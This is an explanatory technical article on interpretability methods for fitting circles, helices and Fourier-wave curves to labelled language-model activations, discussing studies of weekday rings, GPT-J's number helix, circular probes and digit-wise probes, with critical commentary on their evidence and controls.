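# Fitting circles, helices and Fourier curves to neural network activations with known labels

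## What it means to fit a shape to labelled activations

Fitting a shape to labelled activations is a family of methods in interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks work internally. A researcher runs a language model on inputs that differ in a known quantity, such as the weekday or year they mention, and records the model's activations, which are the vectors it computes while processing each input. The researcher then tests whether these vectors lie along a chosen curve, such as a circle or a helix. These methods require the quantity to be known in advance, unlike unsupervised methods such as sparse autoencoders, which look for structure without labels.

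A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that vector. An activation is the model's vector at one layer and one token position. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, a residual-stream activation has 4,096 entries.

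### Seven points for seven days

The days of the week are the standard example. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) put each of the seven days into 20 sentence templates, such as "On Monday, she missed her train", to make 140 prompts for Llama-3.1-8B. The day is the label, the known value attached to each input. Averaging the activations over all prompts that share a label gives a centroid, so there are seven centroids, one per day. The question is whether these seven points form a circle.

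Gupta and colleagues ran one check that doesn't assume a circle. They looked for the shortest closed route through the seven centroids, measuring distances in the full activation space, and found that it visited the days in calendar order. Seven points allow 360 different closed routes, so this is decent evidence about order. It is little evidence of roundness, since a squashed or crumpled loop would give the same result.

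To see the loop, we need to reduce thousands of dimensions to a few that we can plot. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. It ignores the labels, so the top components depend on everything that varies in the prompts. When Gupta and colleagues used sentences that stated a clock time as well as a day, the first component held 19.5% of the variance and tracked the hour almost exclusively. The weekday ring lay in the plane of the second and third components, which held 13.5% and 11.5%, so a plot of only the top two components would have missed the ring. In the plane of the ring, neighbouring days were roughly 44 to 60 degrees apart as seen from the centre, compared with 51.4 degrees for a perfectly even ring. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in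 *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, also criticise PCA for failing to find subspaces that do not line up with the directions of greatest variance.

Averaging also hides how widely individual activations scatter around their centroids. On excerpts of ordinary web text, the typical distance between a single activation and its day's centroid was 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring centroids were only 0.90 of a radius apart. Much of that scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted the activations for all seven days in a common direction. When Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shift, the scatter fell to 0.23 of the radius.

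The choice of label also matters. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. They grouped the activations by the correct answer, so the prompts averaged into their Wednesday centroid need not contain the word "Wednesday". Gupta and colleagues instead averaged activations by the day mentioned in the prompt. Both groups found the days in order around a loop, but the centroids in *Manifold Steering* represent answers and come from activations near the end of the network.

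### Two directions of regression

A plot that looks round is not a measurement, and linear regression supplies one. It predicts one set of numbers as a weighted sum of another set, with the weights that make the total squared error smallest. The usual score is the share of variance explained, R squared:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error of the predictions}}{\text{squared error of always guessing the mean}}$$

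Perfect predictions score 1 and guessing the mean scores 0. The score can fall below 0 on data not used in the fit, where bad weights may predict worse than the mean.

To test for a circle, number the days z = 0 to 6 and give each one a position on a circle of radius 1, f(z) = (cos 2πz/7, sin 2πz/7). Regression can then run either way between this position and the activation x. An encoding fit predicts the activation from the label:

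$$x = c + U f(z) + e$$

A decoding fit, which researchers also call a probe, predicts the circle position from the activation:

$$f(z) = W x + b + \varepsilon$$

In the encoding fit, U holds two directions in activation space and c is the centre, so the fitted curve is in general an ellipse. It is a circle only if the two directions have equal length and are perpendicular. In the decoding fit, W holds two sets of weights, each with one weight per activation entry. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) first uses a decoding fit to determine which functions of the label the activations carry, then an encoding fit to find the directions that carry them.

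The terms "encoding model" and "decoding model" come from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, describe encoding models as predicting brain responses from properties of a stimulus, and decoding models as doing the reverse. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies the terms to artificial networks and warns that they are unrelated to the "encoder" and "decoder" of machine learning.

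What each equation leaves over is very different. In the encoding fit, the remainder e is a whole vector. It contains everything in the activation that the circle does not account for, including the hour, the verb and the rest of the sentence, and all of it counts against the score. Take the clock-time prompts again. A curve confined to the weekday plane could reach an R squared of about 0.24 at most on those activations, however perfect the ring, because three quarters of the variance lies elsewhere. (Fitting the seven centroids instead of the individual activations raises the score, since averaging removes much of e before anyone counts it. The two scores answer different questions.)

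In the decoding fit, the remainder ε is two numbers per input, the errors in the predicted cosine and sine. The rest of the activation does not affect the score, so a decoding fit can succeed using only a tiny part of the activation.

A fit can rely on a direction along which the activations barely vary. In an extreme case from *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) regressed the birth years of 8,000 people on Llama-2-7B's activations at the last token of each name. The regression had an R squared of about 0.93 on the data used to fit it. But the direction it relied on had a variance of 0.021, less than a millionth of the variance of the activations' largest principal component, which was 25,570.

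The model also did not use the probe's direction to predict decade of birth. Emneby and colleagues replaced the value along that direction in one person's activation with the value from another person's, then compared the model's prediction with the second person's decade. The mean squared error was 13.7, the same as without the replacement.

The cause is simple arithmetic. If one writes the activations in terms of their principal components, the regression weight on each component is

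$$w = \frac{\text{covariance of the component with the target}}{\text{variance of the component}}$$

In a finite sample, every component has a small accidental covariance with the birth year. The component's weight is this covariance divided by its variance, so the weight becomes very large when the variance is close to zero. Ridge regression penalizes large weights, which keeps the divisor away from zero. The best penalized probe fitted the data less well, with an R squared of about 0.75, but swapping values along its direction cut the error from 13.7 to 7.1.

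Testing on people left out of the fit reveals much of the problem here. When the data were split this way, the unpenalized probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the penalized probe's error barely changed. But the test misses some cases. In a small transformer that other researchers had trained on synthetic sequences, an unpenalized probe outperformed the penalized one about tenfold on new data, yet changing activations along the unpenalized probe's directions had virtually no effect on the output.

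A direction with low variance can still matter to the network. The penalized direction, which did change the model's predictions, had a variance of 3.83, about 6,700 times smaller than that of the largest component. So neither a poor encoding score nor a good decoding score settles whether the network uses the quantity. According to Kriegeskorte and Douglas, a decoding model tests whether particular information is present in a form the decoder can use, whereas an encoding model should ideally account for the whole response, up to the noise.

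### Why anyone expects a curve

Some quantities have an obvious shape. Weekdays and months repeat, so they suit a circle. A straight line from Monday to Sunday would put those two neighbouring days farthest apart. Years suit a line because they run in order without repeating. Integers also increase without end, but their last digits repeat, so 37, 47 and 57 all end in 7. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work by Rhys Gould and co-authors that found directions in language models responding to numbers with the same remainder after division by ten. A line combined with repeating cycles gives a helix, which is why researchers fit helices to numbers.

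There is also a mathematical reason, which starts with the text that models learn from. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, observe that how often two months appear near each other in text, allowing for how common each one is, depends almost entirely on the number of months between them. They work out the consequences for word embedding models, which are simple models that assign each word a vector using only such counts. In a 12-by-12 table of the associations between months, each row is the row above shifted by one place. The principal directions of any such table are sines and cosines around the year. Because of how the association between months fades with distance, the slowest sine and cosine pair, which makes one full turn per year, has the largest amplitude, and plotting it gives a circle. Faster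 pairs add smaller ripples. Calendar years do not wrap round, so a similar calculation gives an open curve with ripples.

The predicted shapes matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a large language model. The circle of months survived in embeddings of moderate size even after Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months occur together. Their explanation is that many other words vary with the season, and each month's relations to those words are enough to place it on the circle. I think this is good reason both to expect circles and to interpret them with care, because a circle that comes from word statistics may be there whether or not the network computes with it.

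A circle that lies in a plane is easy to read by linear projection, even though it is curved. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 and projected onto the direction that points at Wednesday, Wednesday scores 1, Tuesday and Thursday 0.62, Monday and Friday −0.22, and Saturday and Sunday −0.90. A threshold of 0.8 picks out Wednesday alone, and rotating the direction to point at another day picks out that day instead. This is why Engels and colleagues call their circles linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace, though they deny that the subspace is a single line.

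The best linear prediction of the day's number, 0 to 6, from a position on that circle has an R squared of only 0.66, because the number drops from 6 back to 0 between two neighbouring points on the circle. Modell states the general rule that the shape of the curve determines which functions of the label a linear projection can recover.

### Changing an activation to see what happens

Regression, whether it predicts activations from labels or labels from activations, only shows how the recorded activations relate to the labels. To find out whether the network uses the fitted structure, researchers change the activation and run the rest of the network.

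In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies an activation from one run into the same place in the other, and measures how the output changes. The researcher can also copy only the part of the activation that lies in the plane of a supposed circle or, as in the birth-year experiment, along a single direction. If replacing Monday's position in the plane with Thursday's makes the model answer as though the prompt had mentioned Thursday, then something in that plane affects the answer.

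Steering moves an activation by a chosen amount, either in a fixed direction or along a fitted curve. Wurgaft and colleagues compare both kinds of path between pairs of centroids. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a ring, the straight path from Monday to Thursday passes within about 0.22 radii of the centre, far from every day, while the path along the ring passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

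### Whose circle is it?

The person running a circular fit chooses the circle before seeing any result, by using sines and cosines with a period of seven days. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn against what neuroscientists call the feature fallacy, which is taking a model's success as confirmation of its particular features when many other sets of features would have predicted the data equally well. This is a serious concern with seven centroids in a space of thousands of dimensions, because a linear map can almost always send them exactly onto any seven positions. Tiblias and colleagues address it by treating the shape as one hypothesis among several and scoring the rivals on the same activations, though they report that the scores are often close.

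By contrast, the shortest route and the PCA plot had no circle built into them, yet both put the weekdays in order around a loop. So the weekday ring is not simply an artefact of fitting rings. A good circular fit alone would not have shown this, because it cannot separate what came from the activations from what came from the choice to fit a circle.

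## Regressing activations on a chosen basis: the number helix

Unlike the weekdays, which have a period of seven, the integers have no obvious period, so a researcher must choose which periods to include before fitting waves to them. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) fitted a generalized helix to the activations for the integers 0 to 99 in GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters. Their curve has one linear term and four pairs of sines and cosines. They took three of the four periods from a Fourier transform, which earlier work on arithmetic in neural networks had also used.

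### Fourier structure in earlier networks

A discrete Fourier transform measures how strongly each of a fixed set of waves is present in a list of values. For one activation entry h(n), recorded for N consecutive integers n, it computes

$$F_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} h(n)\left[\cos\frac{2\pi k n}{N} - i\,\sin\frac{2\pi k n}{N}\right]$$

for each whole number k. The wave with index k has period N/k. Repeating this for every entry and combining the magnitudes gives a spectrum, in which a tall peak at k means that the activations contain a strong wave of period N/k. The researcher doesn't pick a period in advance, though the periods have to come from the grid N, N/2, N/3 and so on.

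Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, applied the transform to a one-layer transformer they had trained on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The network's vectors for its input numbers had appreciable strength at only six frequencies. Later parts of the network used five of these, with periods between about 2.2 and 8.1. The network turned each of the inputs a and b into an angle at each of these periods, combined the angles, and scored each candidate answer c by a sum of terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is 2π divided by the period. Every term is largest when c is the correct answer. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% slightly improved it.

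Waves suit that task because addition modulo 113 wraps around. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) also found waves in a model doing ordinary addition, which doesn't wrap around. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of two numbers up to 260. The Fourier spectra of the number-token vectors had peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, as did those of later layers' contributions to the answer.

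To test whether these waves mattered, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out of the outputs of each layer's attention module, which moves information between tokens, and its MLP, which transforms the vector at a single token. Removing waves with periods of about 10 or less from the attention outputs lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 78.4%, and the wrong answers were off by less than 6. Removing waves with longer periods from the MLP outputs lowered accuracy to 35.9%, and the wrong answers were off by multiples of 10. The short waves therefore help determine the last digit, and the long ones give the answer's rough size.

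Zhou and colleagues also trained a GPT-2-XL model from scratch on the sums alone. It had no such peaks and reached only 94.4% accuracy. This suggests that the waves come from earlier training on ordinary text rather than from learning to add.

### Choosing the periods for GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on single integers and recorded the residual stream after the first layer, which they call layer 0. They applied the transform across the integers and averaged the magnitudes over the activation's entries. Among the short periods, the peaks were at 2, 5 and 10. (The paper gives the range of integers as 0 to 360, which would be 361 numbers, but the matrix it analyses has 360 rows.)

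The number of rows can affect whether a peak is visible. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose 360 integers because 360 has many divisors, and they report that the peak at period 2 disappears with 361. This is probably because the spectrum is computed only at whole-number values of k. Period 2 falls exactly on k = 180 with 360 integers, but at k = 180.5 with 361, halfway between two grid points. A pure alternation between even and odd numbers then spreads over several values of k, and its tallest peak keeps only about 64% of its height, which can easily make a modest peak hard to distinguish from the values around it. Periods 5 and 10 fall at k = 72.2 and k = 36.1, much closer to grid points, so their peaks keep about 94% and 98% of their height.

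Choosing 360 did not create the decimal peaks. The numbers 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 and 12 also divide 360, so strong waves with those periods would have shown up just as sharply, but Kantamneni and Tegmark report none. Zhou and colleagues similarly defined their periods as 520/k for a set of 521 numbers, so periods of exactly 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 are among them.

The fourth period, 100, has weaker support from the spectrum. It isn't on the 360-integer grid, where the nearest periods are 90 and 120. A steady upward trend also produces large long-period components, so a strong component there is poor evidence for any particular period. Kantamneni and Tegmark say they are cautious about long periods. They chose 100 partly because of its magnitude and partly because our numerals are base 10.

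The helix also leaves out period 2.5, although Zhou and colleagues had found a peak near it in both GPT-J and GPT-2-XL. Any pattern that depends only on the last digit is a sum of a constant and waves with periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2, which makes nine functions besides the constant. Periods 2, 5 and 10 supply five of the nine. The helix can therefore describe only some last-digit patterns, and the choice of periods determines which ones before the regression begins.

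A further difficulty is that peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 are very common. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found them in every language model they examined and in older word embeddings. The peaks even appear in a list of how often each number occurs in a body of text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others.

To test how informative such peaks are, Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same 10 billion tokens. The LSTM had more power at period 10, but a linear classifier could identify a number's last digit from the LSTM's vectors no better than by guessing. On the transformer's vectors, a linear classifier scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

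This can happen because the power at period 10 and its fractions is exactly proportional to the spread of ten average vectors, one for each last digit. It doesn't depend on how widely individual vectors scatter around those averages, and in the LSTM that scatter hid the differences between digits. Fu and colleagues prove that some power at a period is necessary for a linear classifier to work, but that no amount is sufficient. They criticise Nanda and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues for inferring too much from spectra, although both teams also removed frequencies and measured how much performance fell, which is stronger evidence than a spectrum.

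The same study gives some support to the argument from base 10. When Fu and colleagues trained transformers on addition in base 10, linear classifiers could read off remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. With base 15, they could read off remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15. So when a model learns from arithmetic, the base in which numbers are written can determine the periods. That is a reason to try a period of 10, but not a specific reason to try 100.

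### Building and fitting the curve

Waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 all repeat every ten steps, so they have the same values at 37 and 47. In a blog post about the work, Subhash Kantamneni adds that it is hard to see how a model could compare the sizes of two numbers using waves alone. The first principal component of the activations for the integers 0 to 99 also rises almost in a straight line.

When Kantamneni and Tegmark included larger numbers, this component jumped sharply at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently. They therefore fitted their curve only to the numbers 0 to 99. The spectrum that suggested the periods came mostly from numbers above 99, a slight mismatch with the later experiments, which all use 0 to 99.

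The model for the activation h at layer l and integer a is

$$h_a^l = C\,B(a)^T$$

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]$$

with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. B(a) is a list of nine numbers that depends only on the integer. C is a matrix with nine columns, each of them a direction in activation space.

For a = 37 and period 10, the angle is 3.7 turns, which is equivalent to 0.7 of a turn, or 252 degrees. The cosine and sine of 252 degrees are −0.31 and −0.95. The other entries are computed the same way.

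| Entry of B(a) | a = 37 | a = 38 | a = 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 37 | 38 | 47 |
| cosine, period 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| sine, period 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cosine, period 5 | −0.81 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| sine, period 5 | 0.59 | −0.59 | 0.59 |
| cosine, period 10 | −0.31 | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| sine, period 10 | −0.95 | −0.95 | −0.95 |
| cosine, period 100 | −0.68 | −0.73 | −0.98 |
| sine, period 100 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.19 |

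The short-period waves change most between 37 and 38, while only the linear term and the period-100 pair change between 37 and 47. The period-2 sine is zero for every integer, so only eight of the nine functions vary.

The activations come from the token for the first addend, a, in prompts such as "Output ONLY a number. 37+25=". GPT-J processes text from left to right, so its activation at "37" can't depend on the 25 that follows. Each integer therefore has exactly one activation at each layer, and the fit uses 100 points with no scatter within each integer. The weekday activations were much noisier because the words before the weekday shifted them.

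The fit has three steps:

1. Use PCA to reduce each activation to 100 coordinates. This loses nothing, since 100 points span at most 99 dimensions once their mean is subtracted.
2. Use least squares to find the 100-by-9 matrix that best predicts these coordinates from B(a). Each coordinate gets nine coefficients, fitted to 100 values.
3. Reverse the PCA to turn this matrix into C, which has one row for each of the activation's 4,096 entries.

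To draw the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark map each activation back to the basis by multiplying it by the pseudo-inverse of C, which gives the nine basis values that best account for it. The plots show tidy circles, but some of their regularity comes from the fitting procedure.

### Replacing the activation with the fitted point

Kantamneni and Tegmark judged the fit by activation patching, not by variance explained. Suppose the original prompt is 37 + 25 and the altered prompt is 52 + 25. They ran GPT-J on the altered prompt, but replaced the activation at "52" with the fitted point for 37. They measured how much this raised the logit of 62, the correct answer to the original prompt. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token before it converts scores into probabilities. They averaged the increase over 100 pairs of prompts, using only prompts the model could answer correctly.

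The fitted point replaces the whole activation, so anything about 37 that the nine functions fail to capture is lost. A high score means that the curve alone carries most of what the model needs. Kantamneni and Tegmark compared it with four alternatives:

- the full activation for 37, which shows how large the effect can be without any simplification
- the first nine principal components of that activation
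- a fit with the same four circles but no linear term
- a polynomial fit with the terms a, a², and so on up to a⁹

PCA is a hard baseline to beat in one respect, because it keeps nine coordinates of the activation the model actually computed for 37, whereas the helix has to predict that activation from a formula. However, as with the birth-year probe, the directions with the most variance may not be the ones that most affect the model's output.

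The table gives the increase in logit for each method on six tasks. Each score comes from the layer where that method did best.

| Task | Helix | PCA | Circles only | Polynomial | Full activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 7.21 | 6.13 | 6.83 | 3.09 | 8.34 |
| a − 23 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 6.52 | 2.93 | 7.45 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 5.48 |
| a × 1.5 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.85 | 4.84 | 7.86 |
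| remainder of a after division by 2 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| solve x − a = 0 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 4.34 | 2.98 | 6.70 |

On addition, the helix reproduces 86% of the effect of the full activation, compared with 74% for PCA. That is a strong result for a formula with eight working functions. The linear term adds little, since the circles alone reach 82%. One reason is that the period-100 wave already separates small numbers from large ones and overlaps with the line. So the patching results are good evidence for the waves but much weaker evidence that the curve has to be a helix.

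PCA scores higher than the helix on three tasks. For division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, the gaps are 0.69 and 1.49, so the first nine principal components must contain something the model uses for those tasks that the helix misses. Solving x − a = 0 only requires the model to repeat a, so it is an unusually direct test of whether the helix captures which number the model has read. On this task, the helix reproduces 68% of the full effect and PCA reproduces 71%. That gap is small for an average over 100 prompt pairs, but both methods fall well short of the full activation.

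These results rule out the helix as a complete description of how GPT-J represents integers. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that there may be additional structure but maintain that the model uses the helix for addition. As evidence, they report that removing the helix's directions from the activation harmed addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

The remainder task reveals a weakness in the score. A ninth-degree polynomial can change sign at most nine times, whereas the numbers from 0 to 99 switch between even and odd 99 times, so no weighted sum of the entries in the polynomial's fitted activation could track whether a number is even. Even so, the polynomial scored 0.88, or 90% of the full activation's effect. The score measures only the increase in the correct answer's logit, without subtracting any increase in the wrong answer's. A patch that made both "0" and "1" more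 likely would score well without helping the model choose between them.

### Was the polynomial a serious rival?

The polynomial has as many terms as the helix, but it could hardly have won on addition. A wave with period 10 completes ten cycles between 0 and 99, and a ninth-degree polynomial can capture only about 5% of its variance. It does even worse at periods 5 and 2. It can reproduce the straight line and the single slow turn of the period-100 wave almost perfectly. In effect, then, the polynomial stands for the hypothesis that the model represents only a number's size. (Raw powers up to 99⁹, which is about 9 × 10¹⁷, also strain ordinary computer arithmetic unless one rescales them first.)

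The comparison is a useful test of that hypothesis. The polynomial gets 3.09 on addition and the helix gets 7.21, so size alone is not enough. The two tie on division by 5, which makes sense because the rounded answer depends mostly on size.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also showed that a straight line is not precise enough for reliable addition. They fitted one to GPT-J's number representations, with an R squared of 0.997, and added numbers by adding positions along the line. For answers up to 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J. If the R squared describes how well the line recovers the number, the typical error is about 1.6, which is enough to make most exact sums wrong. A circle with period 10 helps distinguish neighbouring integers because it places them 36 degrees apart.

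The polynomial cannot represent last digits, so the helix beating it doesn't show whether the model's last-digit pattern consists of waves. A stronger baseline would include the last digit without assuming waves, for example by fitting a line plus a separate, unconstrained vector for each of the ten last digits. This would use more parameters, but it includes the waves of periods 2, 5 and 10 as special cases. If it did no better than the helix in patching, that would be evidence that the last-digit pattern consists of those waves. If it did much better, the waves would be only part of the pattern.

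### The controls

A regression with enough free coefficients can fit almost anything, so Kantamneni and Tegmark ran several checks. In the first, they shuffled the integers before fitting, so that the activation for 37 might carry the label 82. The fitted curve had almost no effect when they patched it in, as expected, since eight functions fitted to 100 unrelated points explain only about 8% of the variance on average. The real fit therefore depends on a relationship between the activations and the order of the integers. But shuffling destroys every such relationship, so this control can't show that waves describe the order better than another ordered curve would.

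They also fitted the helix on 80% of the integers and patched in its predictions for the other 20%. The helix and the circles still scored higher than PCA, so the curve predicts activations for held-out numbers. However, a random split would almost certainly leave examples of every last digit in the fitted set, so a method that only stored one vector per last digit, plus a trend, could also pass this test.

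To test for continuity, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a third check. They fitted a helix to every integer that does not end in 3, then projected 3, 13, 23 and so on up to 93 into its space. Each landed roughly where it should, with 93 falling between 89 and 95. They regard this as evidence of a true curved manifold, meaning a continuous surface or curve on which nearby positions represent nearby values. But they used only the linear term and the period-100 pair, so the check shows that the slow part of the curve is smooth and does not test the last-digit circles. Repeating it with the full helix would be more informative, because the waves can be used to predict where numbers ending in 3 should lie from the nine other digits, which a list of memorised digit vectors would not allow.

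For helices with fewer periods, Kantamneni and Tegmark tried every combination of their four periods and kept the one with the best patching score. In Pythia-6.9B, another open model, the best single period was 100 and the best pair was 10 and 100. So 100, which they had chosen partly because of base 10, was the most useful of the four, but they didn't compare it with nearby periods such as 90 or 120.

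GPT-J's MLP neurons provide better evidence for all four periods. For the roughly 1% of neurons that matter most for addition, the inputs vary periodically with the sum a + b, most commonly with periods close to 2, 5, 10 and 100. This evidence doesn't rely on the spectrum of the activations at a.

### Other models and the answer token

The helix also did well on the token for a in Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, scoring higher than the alternatives for most numbers of parameters. In GPT-J, it also worked on the second number, b.

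Kantamneni and Tegmark then asked whether the model builds a helix for the answer at the last token of the prompt. They propose that GPT-J combines the helices for a and b into one for a + b, much as the small network of Nanda and colleagues combined angles. They found that, at some layers, a nine-function helix for a + b fitted the last token's activations better than 27 principal components did, but they could not isolate the step in which the model would combine the angles.

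Sums can reach 198, so this helix extends past the break at 100. Because all four waves repeat every 100 steps, 62 and 162 differ only in the linear term. That term therefore matters more here than it did for the inputs.

The last-token fit was noticeably weaker in Llama-3.1-8B. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama may also use other methods to add, perhaps because its MLPs have a different design. Llama was also the most accurate of the three models, answering 98.0% of the sums correctly, compared with 80.5% for GPT-J and 77.2% for Pythia. Since the helix fit worst in the most accurate model, the GPT-J result may not extend to more capable models.

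Later work has broadened the evidence for wave-like representations of numbers in general. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that probes based on sine waves could recover numbers from six models reading ordinary language, and did not perform systematically worse than other probes on any of them.

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) follows Kantamneni and Tegmark in describing the digits 0 to 9 with a constant and waves of periods 10, 5 and 2. Ten functions would guarantee a good fit to ten digits, but this basis has only six. In a model that had learned multiplication through implicit chain of thought, PCA placed the digits at the corners of a pentagonal prism, with even digits on one pentagon and odd digits on the other. The period-5 and period-2 waves together produce exactly this arrangement. Because PCA does not use the labels,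 the prism is evidence for those two periods that the regression alone could not provide.

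## Predicting sines and cosines from activations: circular and Fourier probes

A circular probe predicts the label's position on an assumed circle from the activation, so it is a decoding fit, unlike the helix regression. With Monday as day 0, the target for day j is f(j) = (cos 2πj/7, sin 2πj/7), which gives (1, 0) for Monday, (0.62, 0.78) for Tuesday and (−0.22, 0.97) for Wednesday. The probe is an affine map, which computes each coordinate as a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant.

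To read a day from a new activation, the researcher takes the angle of the predicted point and ignores its distance from the centre. If the probe returns (−0.15, 0.80), the angle is about 101 degrees. The closest day is Wednesday, which lies at 103 degrees, 51 degrees from the days on either side.

With only a few dozen prompts, a probe on the full activation could overfit and match every target exactly. Researchers therefore often use PCA first to reduce each activation to about five coordinates, which leaves only ten weights for the whole circle. The probe then misses anything outside the five directions of greatest variance.

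### Circles for weekdays and months

Engels and colleagues built circular probes from prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". They used every combination of seven days and seven durations (49 prompts) and of twelve months and twelve durations (144 prompts). They recorded the activation at the token that names the day or month. The duration comes earlier in the prompt and can affect this activation, so each day has seven slightly different activations.

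Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the weekday questions and 143 of the month questions correctly. Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125.

They then used the probe to change the day. Say the prompt asks for two days after Monday and the new day is Friday. The patched activation is

$$x^{*} = \bar{x} + W^{\top}P^{+}\left(f(\text{Friday}) - PW\bar{x}\right)$$

Here x̄ is the mean activation over all prompts, W maps an activation to its coordinates along the five principal components, and P is the probe. The pseudo-inverse P⁺ converts a desired change in the probe's output into the smallest change in the five coordinates that produces it. The result is the mean activation moved to Friday's place on the circle.

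This is a demanding test because the formula uses only the label "Friday" and copies nothing from a prompt about Friday. It also removes any other trace of Monday in the activation. The model can still get the duration from the earlier token "Two".

Engels and colleagues measured the logit of the original answer, Wednesday, minus the logit of the new answer, Sunday. A negative score means the patch worked. They averaged this difference over every prompt and alternative label, for a total of 294 weekday patches and 1,584 month patches. For comparison, they also tried replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day, copying only that activation's top five principal components, and substituting the mean activation.

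In the early layers of both models, the circular patch had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation. It usually did better than copying the five principal components, but the comparison is uneven because the PCA patch left the rest of the activation unchanged, and any information about Monday that remained there could counteract the patch.

In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the circular patch gave an average score of −2.58 on weekdays, or odds of about 13 to 1 in favour of the new answer. The effect faded after layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token.

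The probe did not transfer well between layers. When Engels and colleagues used the layer 8 probe to patch layer 6, the score was 0.029, meaning no effect. A plane they found at layer 8 with a sparse autoencoder still had an effect at layer 6, with a score of −2.32. A probe fitted to 49 prompts may rely partly on details of one layer that neighbouring layers don't share.

To check that the angle matters, they placed layer 5 activations of Mistral 7B at 100 angles and at distances from 0 to 2 from the centre. The pattern of answers indicated that the angle encodes the day. Points between the days also seem meaningful. In a PCA plot of layer 30, "very late on Monday" lay further towards Tuesday than "very early on Monday", which was shifted towards Sunday.

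### One circle for each digit

A researcher can place a whole integer on one circle or place each of its digits on a separate circle. Levy and Geva (2024) compared these options in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*.

The suspicion that models represent digits separately came from the mistakes they make. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. With four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit. A model that stored only a slightly noisy total would usually miss by one or two.

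Each digit position has its own probe, which is trained to predict (cos 2πt/b, sin 2πt/b) for a digit t in base b. Levy and Geva trained the probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. They counted a prediction as correct only if every digit was right. In base 10, the average accuracy from layer 3 onwards was 0.91 for Llama 3 8B and 0.92 for Mistral 7B. In other bases it was typically no higher than 0.2, although base 5 did better than most. A probe that used a single circle for the whole value was right less than 1% of the time.

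The whole-value result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probe that uses a single circle could fail even if the activations held a good approximate value. With 2,000 numbers on one circle, neighbours are 0.18 degrees apart, so an error of 0.09 degrees is enough to give the wrong number. A digit probe in base 10 can be off by almost 18 degrees and still give the right digit.

The comparison between bases is fairer because bases 9 and 11 also need four digits to write numbers up to 2,000, and their digits are 40 and 33 degrees apart, close to the 36 degrees of base 10. So the advantage of base 10 does not come from an easier target.

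The digit circles appear in both Mistral 7B, which receives each digit as a separate token, and Llama 3 8B, which has a single token for every integer up to 999, so the way the text is split into tokens does not alone explain them. Levy and Geva's Llama probes also worked to some extent on the words "zero" to "fifty", which were not in their training data, reaching 68.6% accuracy at layer 14.

Changing a digit was much harder than reading it. Levy and Geva reversed the signs of a digit's cosine and sine at layer 3, in prompts of the form "375 + 0 =", for all the numbers from 0 to 999. For example, the tens digit of 375 is 7, which is at 252 degrees, or (−0.31, −0.95). Reversing both signs gives 72 degrees, the position of 2, so the number should become 325.

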